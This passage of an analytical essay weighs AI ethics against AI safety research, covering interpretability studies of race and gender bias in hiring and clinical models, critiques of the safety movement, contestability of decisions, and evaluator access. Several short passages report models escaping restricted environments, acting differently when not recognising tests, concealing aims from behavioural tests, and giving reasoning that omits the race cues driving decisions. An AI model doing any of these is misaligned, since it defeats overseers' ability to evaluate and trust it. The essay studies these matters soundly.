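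Their best evidence for this is the harm caused by safety measures. Several papers in their collection found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, worked against racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers described the problem as one of ethics, but when a safety measure harms some of the people it is meant to protect, that seems to be a safety problem too.

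The rest of the evidence may have a more ordinary explanation. Researchers use the vocabulary of the conference they are writing for, and fairness research already had its own vocabulary before safety became popular. Researchers who leave discrimination to fairness specialists don't necessarily think it is trivial.

Labels can have consequences, though, because frontier laboratories publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require them to add safeguards to a model. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for discrimination. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Under most of the others, a model could reject qualified Black job applicants at twice the rate of white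 ones without triggering a requirement to add safeguards. A laboratory could reply that employment law already forbids this, whereas few laws deal with a model that escapes its developers' control. But leaving discrimination to employment law is reasonable only where someone enforces that law.

A funder needs to know what another year of work would change, and neither argument about scale shows this. AI causes only a small part of anti-Blackness, and research on model internals might remove only a small part of the danger of extinction. For the hospital algorithm, the answer was fairly clear, because Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a different prediction target would nearly double the Black share of the highest-scoring patients. Nobody has a comparable figure for deception, although there is more evidence than when Tegmark and Hinton spoke. Models have since escaped restricted environments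 and behaved differently when researchers suppressed their recognition that they were being tested.

Roytburg and Miller identify a "distraction argument" on the ethics side, which holds that concern about unlikely disasters diverts talent, money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. They call the result "deferred justice", since equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with the future risks. The conference figures provide little evidence of diversion, but the moral complaint doesn't depend on it. Someone could accept that ethics research lost nothing and still object that almost all of the growth went to safety. The wait for equality also has no obvious end, because a more capable model will always bring new risks.

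They also describe engineers' complaint that ethics research makes demands for justice or inclusion that are too vague to implement. That complaint is fair to some of the literature, but not to the hospital study, which identified the faulty target and tested replacements.

Not everyone on the ethics side dismisses long-term risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously alongside present ones. They think extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about AI both weaken its governance, and they want more attention to accountability. They are criticising the wider debate rather than interpretability, and much research on model internals would be compatible with what they ask for.

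### Gebru and Torres on the movement's origins

Some critics think safety researchers rank harms as they do because of the movements their ideas came from. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known version of this argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have, and longtermists treat the distant future as a central moral concern. The other movements have overlapping hopes for space settlement, superhuman intelligence and better reasoning.

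In a paper, Gebru and Torres try to explain why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, asks the same question on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that the values behind the goal are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain. Torres applies this idea to the dispute between AI's boosters and its "doomers" in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and argues that both groups share the same origins. Neither the paper nor the article is about mechanistic interpretability.

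Ozy Brennan concedes part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with links to effective altruism. An outsider to Silicon Valley might notice that people who disagree fiercely about AI all expect it to transform the world, but Brennan argues that they can share this premise without sharing a creed. Brennan points out that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that large funders in the movement spend money on people alive today as well as on the future. Seth Lazar, who has argued for a sociotechnical approach to safety, has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

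The lineage might still help explain what the movement overlooks, which is how Silva and Oduro read their results. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. If safety researchers had done so as often as ethics researchers, about 40 papers would have. But Silva and Oduro coded race only in safety and ethics papers, so their data can't show whether papers in technical fields unconnected to the movement, such as those on the reliability of image classifiers, name Black communities any more often. If they don't, the cause may be the habits of computer science rather than an inheritance from eugenics.

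Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history: engineers can use established methods to test a system built for a specific purpose, but they can't properly test one whose purpose nobody has defined. The hospital algorithm had a definite job, so Obermeyer and colleagues could say what doing it badly would mean. Nobody can give such a description for a model that people use to write poems, diagnose rashes and run other software. This might be a reason not to build general-purpose models, but companies already sell them. Kästner and Crook argue that the difficulty of listing every test is then a reason to study how the models work inside.

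Brennan believes the main disagreement between Torres and longtermists is "about factual matters", since anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This is largely right when the estimates are far apart, say 10% and one in a million. When people agree that the chance is tiny, the moral disagreement about how to weigh it remains. The estimates are also hard to separate from the community that makes them, because people who mostly talk to others with the same expectations may never hear a good reason to revise them.

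### A ranking from within interpretability

Vilas and colleagues take a view on priorities without joining this dispute. They study what they call inner interpretability, which is close to mechanistic interpretability, and they spend most of their paper defending it. They argue that researchers too often stop after finding a component that affects a behaviour. Borrowing from neuroscience, they ask for a fuller account of what a model computes and why, by what steps, with which basic operations, and in which parts of the network.

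In the impact statement, they write that interpretability should ultimately help make AI safer to interact with and more energy-efficient, but that "other lines of work are more urgent" for those purposes. They name better curation of training data, citing a study of hateful content in datasets of images and text, and responsible use with respect to carbon emissions. They say the problems this work addresses are well documented and people can act on them now, while the benefits of interpretability are "currently more speculative".

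Researchers rarely rank their own subject below others in print, and this ranking supports the critics on harms like these. A company that knows its training data contains hateful material can start removing it before anyone has mapped the model's circuits. But Vilas and colleagues did not compare interpretability with other ways of detecting a concealed aim. Cleaning the data may not prevent such an aim, because a model could acquire it from training data that looks harmless to everyone who inspects it.

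## Whether work on model internals can find and reduce bias

The claim that one set of tools serves both fairness and safety is easier to check than most in this dispute, because since 2024 several teams have applied mechanistic interpretability techniques to race and gender bias. Such papers are rare, but they include one strong result on simulated hiring and several weaker ones, mostly on medicine.

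Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt, which concerned gender and occupation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they built circuits out of sparse autoencoder features and used them in a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the features that influence a classifier and deletes any that seem irrelevant to its task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the example of deleting features that detect feminine pronouns from a model that relies partly on gender to decide whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. Marks and colleagues report that deleting irrelevant features helped a classifier generalise beyond its training data.

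Pronouns are an easy case because people agree that they have no bearing on whether someone is qualified to be a nurse. A feature for career breaks would be harder, since one analyst might keep it as evidence of experience and another might delete it because women take more breaks.

### Hiring decisions by language models

Samuel Marks later joined Anthropic and studied hiring bias with Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), they asked language models which applicants should get an interview for a job in information technology. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, so any difference in outcome had to come from those signals.

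Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove such gaps. Karvonen and Marks got much the same result with a simple prompt, then made the prompt more realistic by naming the company, Meta, and adding the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral Small 24B recommended Black candidates 11.6 percentage points more often than White candidates, compared with 2.0 points before. Both figures are averages across four anti-bias instructions.

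Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Asking for reasons first made the gaps shrink or disappear, but they returned when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. For that test they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The gaps generally favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, and they also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

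The instructions clearly failed, but the reason is less clear. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gap remained when they deleted it. One instruction explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, and Gemini still favoured Black candidates by about 11 points, so the models hadn't simply missed that this also counts as discrimination. Karvonen and Marks conclude that real prompts combine too many details for any one wording to work in all of them. This fits their results but doesn't explain why the models favour disadvantaged groups.

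The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name or pronoun changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. Safety researchers worry about this kind of omission, and here it occurred in ordinary office work. One résumé described about 20 years in military and government IT. The model granted an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, on the grounds that those skills would transfer to Meta, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for lack of experience at a modern technology company.

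### Moving activations to a neutral point

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks looked for directions in the models' activations that tracked race and gender. They used a separate set of short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, in which only the person's demographic details varied. At each layer, they averaged the activations for one group, subtracted the average for the other, and rescaled the result to get a direction u. They then worked out where each group's average lay along u, and took the midpoint, b. While the model read a résumé, they changed every activation v to

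v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose the average for White applicants is at 5 and the average for Black applicants is at 1. Then b is 3, and the formula moves every activation to 3 along that direction while leaving the perpendicular directions alone. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every word. Setting the position to zero instead, which is simpler, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

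The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged across the four instructions and calculated from the detailed results for the Meta prompt. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black or female candidates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | MMLU change |
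|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks say that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. They tested the method only on open models, whose weights anyone can download, because it needs access to activations.

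In the most persuasive test, Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Mistral favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the intervention, it favoured candidates from the mostly White colleges by about 1 point, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using different signals in invented scenarios. College names also indicate prestige, but intervening on a direction for race would be unlikely to close the gap if prestige were the only cause.

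The method, called affine concept editing, comes from research on why models refuse requests, a standard topic in AI safety, so one technique did serve both safety research and bias reduction. But Karvonen and Marks didn't need a circuit or a sparse autoencoder, and they didn't trace how a model reaches a hiring decision. Their success is evidence for intervening on activations, but much weaker evidence for the larger ambition of reverse-engineering a model.

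They tried using sparse autoencoders as an early warning, to see whether models that looked fair in simple tests contained signs of the bias that appeared later. They saw a suggestive correlation but drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

### A worked case

The results for Mistral Small 24B when it was instructed to check its assessment for hidden assumptions show what closing a gap can involve. Each of the 111 résumés appeared under a man's and a woman's name for each race, giving 222 applications per racial group.

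Before the intervention, the model recommended interviews for 80 of the White applicants (36.0%) and 113 of the Black applicants (50.9%), a gap of 14.9 points. Afterwards, it recommended 78 White applicants (35.1%) and 74 Black applicants (33.3%), a gap of 1.8 points in favor of White applicants. The gap shrank mainly because the model recommended 39 fewer Black applicants, compared with two fewer White applicants.

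That may be the right correction if favoured applicants had been getting interviews because of their names that their résumés didn't justify. But the intervention doesn't always work by lowering the favoured group's rate. Averaged across the instructions, Mistral's overall acceptance rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, while Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. An employer would want to know about these unintended changes before using the method.

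Nearly equal rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. The final gap of four interviews could mean that the model treated only four pairs of matching applications differently, or that it treated 40 pairs differently, favouring the White applicant in 22 and the Black applicant in 18. The rates also do not show whether the model picked good candidates, because the experiment did not measure how well anyone would do the job.

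Tests that give everyone the same résumé miss another kind of inequality. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting a race or gender into a résumé breaks the usual connections between that trait and the rest of a person's record. A model could score matched résumés identically and still penalise women for career breaks, as in the invented executive example, or Black applicants who had less chance to work at a well-known company. *PopResume* therefore uses résumés that keep these connections and tries to separate the paths through which a group's disadvantage affects the score.

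### Race in clinical notes

The results in medicine are weaker. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. By copying and amplifying the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" in just one middle layer, they could make every invented patient a man.

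Race was harder to change than gender. Both early and middle layers affected it, and Ahsan and colleagues got better results by patching several neighbouring layers at once. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research that uses internals to change models, describes the same contrast between race and gender in several models.

Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to measure bias. They gave OLMo 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. Patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised the share of yes answers by 8.25 points, and patching in "Female" instead of "Male" raised it by 3.5. Stating the patient's race or gender in the prompt produced gaps in the same direction, of 4.3 and 3.6 points, so an auditor with no access to the model's internals could have found both. Ahsan and colleagues used patching because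 it might reveal bias that doesn't appear when a prompt names a group. But their 8.25-point estimate for race had a margin of 5.8 points, so it is weak evidence that patching revealed more bias than the prompt did.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models to find the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black patient. In both models, this feature responded to mentions of African American identity, as expected, but also to stigmatising subjects such as cocaine and incarceration. This is the best evidence here that studying internals can find bias, because nobody had to guess the associations in advance and write a test for them.

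When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature and asked whether a patient might become belligerent, the share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The experiment shows that the models contain a harmful association, but not how often it affects ordinary answers, because the researchers strengthened the feature artificially.

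Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce the bias. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and deleting the feature reduced it to 46%.

The order reversed on more realistic tasks. The models read patient notes or medical scenarios that were identical except for race, and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. Following Marks and colleagues' procedure, Ahsan and Wallace deleted all the features that seemed to concern race. This had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse, making the model lean towards yes for white patients.

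Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. Deleting all of these features could remove information that a doctor needs. And if researchers have to check whether each medical feature stands in for race, they still have to do the work they wanted the tool to do.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a similar spread in three other open models. They asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect clues in clinical notes, such as needing an interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues then identified neurons that promoted words such as "Asian" and reversed their effect on the cases the models had got wrong, which corrected about 80% of Llama's answers. Intervening on neurons for countries and languages worked less well, and too strong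 an intervention made one model answer "Unknown" 63% of the time.

This is a limited success. Reversing the neurons that promote "Asian" will naturally make a model give that answer less often, and a hospital has little reason to want better guesses about race. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment, where bias could harm patients.

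A direction that works on one task may also fail on another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) took a representation of race from simulated college admissions and used it on hiring. The transfer lowered their bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 in one Gemma model but failed in Llama 3.2. Karvonen and Marks had more success with transfer, but an organisation couldn't assume a direction would transfer without testing its own model on its own task.

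### Cheaper methods

Karvonen and Marks compared their method with instructions, but their main experiment allowed a simpler alternative. Race and gender appeared only in the names and pronouns, so deleting those would have made the paired résumés identical and removed any systematic gap between them without changing the model. The test with college affiliations is more useful to employers because deleting names isn't enough there.

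Other evidence suggests that real résumés are full of such clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 variants of 100 nameless résumés by adding hobbies, languages and volunteering typical of different groups in Singapore. The 18 language models they tested could usually infer ethnicity and gender from these details. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the preference for Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found is not universal. Asking the models to explain themselves may have made the bias worse.

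*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), by contrast, reports no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups, although strengthening or weakening a direction for expertise changed how often models recommended hiring someone. Whether there is any bias to remove depends on the model, the prompt and the people in the test.

Prompt instructions also have mixed results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can shift or reverse a bias. It tests instructions and the removal of personal details because employers can use both without access to a model's weights. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) had a model retrieve outside information as part of a longer workflow before it suggested diagnoses. This reduced explicit racial bias on some measures but not others.

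Broader research on steering models is another reason to be cautious about choosing the more technical option. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often did better than interpretability methods. Hu and colleagues write that Karvonen and Marks's method is more robust than fine-tuning, but Karvonen and Marks compared it only with prompts. The sensible order for an employer is probably to remove what the model doesn't need to see, test realistic prompts, and then intervene on activations if a gap remains, a step that Karvonen and Marks have shown can work.

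### Who decided what counted as bias

The critics ask not only whether a method works but also who chose the problem and whether the people it affects had any say. In the four studies of hiring and medicine that examined models' internals in the most depth, the researchers chose the problems themselves.

| Study | What counted as bias | Comparison without internals |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Different interview rates for the same résumés | Four anti-bias instructions, which did worse |
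| Ahsan and colleagues | Different answers about the same patients | Stating race or gender in the prompt, which revealed the same trend |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Different answers about the same patients | Anti-bias instructions, which did worse on invented patients and better on realistic tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong guesses about patients' race | None |

None of the four teams describes consulting job applicants or patients, and none tested a system that an employer or hospital was using. Real patients contributed to the clinical studies only through their medical records.

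Existing datasets largely determined whom the researchers studied. Karvonen and Marks considered only the categories Black and White, male and female, which they say reflects the data and earlier work they built on. Hu and colleagues had clinical notes from only three patients recorded as Native American or Alaska Native, and none from Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, so they left these groups out of their clinical analysis. A method that needs many examples of a group will miss people who rarely appear in the records, and some may rarely appear because they struggle to get care.

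Consultation would matter more in some of these studies than in others. Few applicants would likely argue that Tamika Williams and Todd Baker should get different answers for the same résumé, and employment law already covers such cases. Medicine is less straightforward because race can be associated with medically relevant facts. Ahsan and Wallace therefore tried to remove the influence of race only where they judged it irrelevant, rather than give every racial group the same rate of positive answers. This is a reasonable aim, but patients and doctors might disagree with the researchers about where race is irrelevant.

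A narrow definition of bias can also miss the main harm. For example, neutralising a direction for race in the hospital algorithm would have left it predicting costs, which was the wrong target. Researchers might have found that problem sooner through a patient who had been refused extra care than through a feature in the model.

The hiring experiment refutes the claim that research on internals cannot address discrimination. The method worked on four models, including with a signal the researchers hadn't used to find the direction, and it succeeded where instructions had failed. The clinical studies show that such methods don't work in every setting, and that a sentence in the prompt can work better. But neither result addresses the complaint about participation. If Karvonen and Marks had shown the worked case to a group of Black job applicants, someone might have asked why closing the gap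 meant 39 fewer interviews for Black applicants and only two fewer for White applicants. There may be a good reason, but the researchers would have had to explain it to the people affected.

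## Who can inspect a model and use what is found

Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in the hiring recommendations of commercial models, but they could test their remedy, which changes a direction in a model's activations, only on open models. Although anyone can send a résumé to a commercial model and record the answer, a researcher who wants to change its activations has to run the model on a computer they control or persuade the developer to make the change.

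Most interpretability methods need this kind of access. Orgad and colleagues point out that worries about the most powerful models motivate much of the research, yet companies often keep the weights of those models private. Only the developer of a closed model, and the people it gives access to, can trace the model's circuits. Lindsey and colleagues could run the Dallas experiment on Claude because they worked at Anthropic.

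### What outsiders can learn from open models

When a model's weights are open, outsiders can study it with the same basic methods as the laboratory's own staff. Researchers carried out the clinical studies of race and gender without asking anyone's permission, but they were specialists. Orgad and colleagues count technical complexity as a separate barrier, because users need to understand model internals and know specialised software libraries. A patients' group could download the same weights as a university but lack the expertise to inspect them.

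Findings about an open model are best treated as hypotheses about a closed one, because two networks trained on similar text may learn similar associations but represent them differently. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to test whether circuits and features transfer between models of different sizes, and from toy settings to frontier models. They also warn that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, so its results may not hold in realistic use. In the bias experiments, a method that transferred between tasks in one model failed to do so in another.

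Outsiders can still use a hypothesis about one model to decide what to test in another. Karvonen and Marks used an intervention to link Mistral's preference for candidates from historically Black colleges to a direction for race. Someone could send the same résumés to a closed model and compare its answers. A difference would show that the closed model also responds to the colleges, but not that it does so through a representation of race. A discrimination complaint may depend on that difference rather than on the mechanism behind it.

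Behavioural tests may not be enough to reveal a concealed aim, since a model that recognises tests could pass all of them. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the evidence that models recognise tests supports its warning. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not clarify what that means in practice.

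### Knowledge, goals and power

Even people who have a model's weights want different things from an explanation. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to sorting people into experts and novices, and offer a way to describe how their needs differ. The paper is about interpretable machine learning in general.

"Beyond Expertise and Roles" distinguishes formal knowledge learned from textbooks, instrumental knowledge of how to use tools, and personal knowledge gained from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. In hiring, an engineer may know how training works, a recruiter may know how to read a résumé, and a rejected applicant may know why women in her town leave work at 35. The applicant would rank lowest on a scale from novice to expert, but she might be the only one of the three who could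 recognise a model's mistake about those women.

Suresh and colleagues describe people's goals separately from their knowledge, so that no goal is tied to one job. For example, the people a system affects may notice its errors first, even though debugging a model is usually considered a task for engineers. Other goals include complying with regulations, justifying or contesting a decision, and learning how an organisation uses one's data.

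A five-year-old review of 58 papers on interpretability found that 21 discussed debugging or improving a model and 21 discussed justifying decisions (a paper could count towards both). Seven discussed contesting a decision, and these mostly argued that people had a legal need to do so, rather than building methods to help them. The low figure is more striking because the sample excluded papers that introduced a technique without considering its users.

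Suresh and colleagues think power should influence how people use the framework, though it isn't a separate dimension. Researchers, developers and the institutions that employ them usually hold power over the people a system affects, and formal knowledge also brings status. Suresh and colleagues use an idea from critical race theory, that powerful people tend to support goals that also serve their own interests. They expect explanations designed without involving the people affected to suit executives and engineers.

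Their example is a mortgage applicant in a neighbourhood that lenders have long discriminated against. If the bank tells her she would have received the loan with $3,000 more income, it puts the burden of change on her. Evidence that the model treats her neighbourhood arbitrarily would help her challenge the bank. Both explanations could be accurate, but the bank has a reason to prefer the first.

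There is some evidence on whether companies would involve people like her. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The documents recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power over decisions and allow public scrutiny, among other reasons. The practitioners mostly involved them for commercial reasons, such as customer value and compliance. The study covers AI development in general, and 99 of the survey participants came from an online research panel, so it can't show how frontier laboratories design interpretability tools. But it suggests that industry rarely consults stakeholders for the purpose Suresh and colleagues have in mind.

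### A rejected applicant receives a list of features

Suppose Carla applies for a job as a bookkeeper. Software extracts a record from her résumé, and a model uses the record to estimate how likely she is to do the job well, on a scale of 0 to 100. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60, and Carla scores 57. When she asks why, the company sends her a list of the features that were active when the model processed her record. The table shows three of these features, with invented numbers. Carla receives only the first two columns.

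| Feature label | Activation | Effect on score per unit | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting software | 9 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Formal writing | 6 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Gap in employment | 2 | −3.0 | −6.0 |

The feature that hurt Carla most is at the bottom because activation measures how strongly a feature is present, not how it affects the score. The company could correct this by sending the whole table. Carla could then work out that she would have scored 63 without the gap, if the contributions add up. In a real network they often don't.

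Carla would still not know what criterion the employer applied. The table doesn't include the threshold of 60 or a reason why a gap should count against a bookkeeper. It also doesn't show whether her record is right. Carla has no gap. The software recorded that her last job ended in 2023 instead of 2025, and the feature responded correctly to the false date.

She also needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a decision, but only if it was solely automated. If a recruiter had glanced at the score before rejecting her, the employer might argue that the article didn't apply.

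### What it takes to overturn a decision

Two papers from 2026, both about algorithmic decisions and explainable AI in general, examine what Carla would need. The stricter, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and asks what to change before applying again.

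Freiesleben and colleagues prove that several popular kinds of explanation, even combined with correct intuitions, show only that a model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. Suppose Carla learns that an almost identical applicant with one more month of experience would have got an interview. If two people this similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the other applicant's.

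They then identify evidence that, by the decision-maker's own standards, should overturn a decision. One kind shows that a record is false. If Carla can prove when her job ended, and the model gives her 63 once someone enters the right date, the employer can defend the rejection only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see her record and try other inputs, but she doesn't need the weights.

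Disagreement between equally good models is another kind. Suppose that Carla's record had been accurate, and that the company trained ten models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point. All ten perform equally well overall, but six reject her and four accept her. If she deserves an interview on the basis of her record, six models are wrong, and if she doesn't, four are. The estimated chance that a model drawn from this group misjudges her is therefore at least

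min(6/10, 4/10) = 40%

This assumes the employer has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. Even a perfect circuit diagram of that model would explain only one of the ten and would not show that the others disagreed.

A person can also present relevant evidence that the model never considered. If the gap had been real, Carla might have shown that she kept a family business's accounts during that time. The employer probably couldn't calculate what this should add to her score, so the two of them would have to negotiate.

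Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model are not enough on their own. They don't analyse mechanistic interpretability, but they expect the conclusion to apply to it too. They are right about Carla's false date. But they deliberately leave out ethical grounds for contesting a decision, including discrimination, where evidence from a model's internals is more likely to be useful.

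In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) first consider discrimination. In their account, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. The statement "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could meet that standard.

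Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have earned him an interview. But he would also have had to show that his illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs supported the second point, and no analysis of the model could have provided those reports.

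Testing for discrimination can also require many questions. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. If each of n traits has one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, or three for two traits and 1,023 for ten. A company that chooses which answers to disclose can leave out the damaging one. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Access to internals might reduce the work, since an analyst could look for directions that represent the traits and intervene on several together, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender.

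### Using the evidence on her behalf

Carla could have an expert interpret the features for her, just as a lawyer in a lawsuit over faulty brakes would hire an engineer to examine the car. Huang and Grote allow for expert help, and Suresh and colleagues note that lawyers, judges and activists may also want to contest decisions. An auditor with access to the model could check whether the employment-gap feature works against women across thousands of applications. If it does, a regulator could order the employer to reconsider all the applications, including those from women who never complained.

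This is a good reply, and it means a circuit diagram can be useful to people who couldn't read one. But it also depends on several other people doing their part. Orgad and colleagues' table of audiences for interpretability research in general lists developers, deployment engineers, domain experts, end users, and policymakers and auditors, but not people subject to a decision. The end users in the table can trust or override a model's output, and Carla can do neither. Orgad and colleagues do mention recourse, a separate line of research that helps people get a different result in future.

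Orgad and colleagues recommend giving policymakers and auditors summaries of a whole system, which regulators could use to enforce compliance or transparency. They would judge research for this audience by whether it gives regulators more feasible options. For example, it might support an audit or confirm that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, at a lower cost than pausing its deployment. People outside the field would also need to be able to understand the results. But Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for open-weight models.

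That problem is less serious for Carla than for a company that wants to show its model doesn't discriminate. The company would have to rule out every mechanism by which the model might discriminate, while Carla's auditor needs to find only one and confirm, by intervening on it, that it changes the model's decisions.

Getting access to the model is the harder problem. If an employer rents a closed model through an online service, neither the employer nor Carla can inspect its internals. Her auditor would need help from the developer, which has never dealt with her and may have commercial reasons to refuse. A court or regulator with the right legal powers could compel the developer to cooperate, but under a voluntary scheme the developer decides who gets access.

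### What the pledged evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. It is still unclear whether those evaluators will be able to study the models' internals.

The most detailed terms are for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, published in October, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters did not report whether METR can read the weights or record activations.

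METR would find it hard to trace a circuit independently because its access excludes the architecture, which is the plan of a network's parts and how they connect. It might still be able to use Anthropic's own interpretability tools, if its access extends to them, but then it would depend on features that Anthropic had found and labelled.

METR's right to publish is stronger. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

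These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

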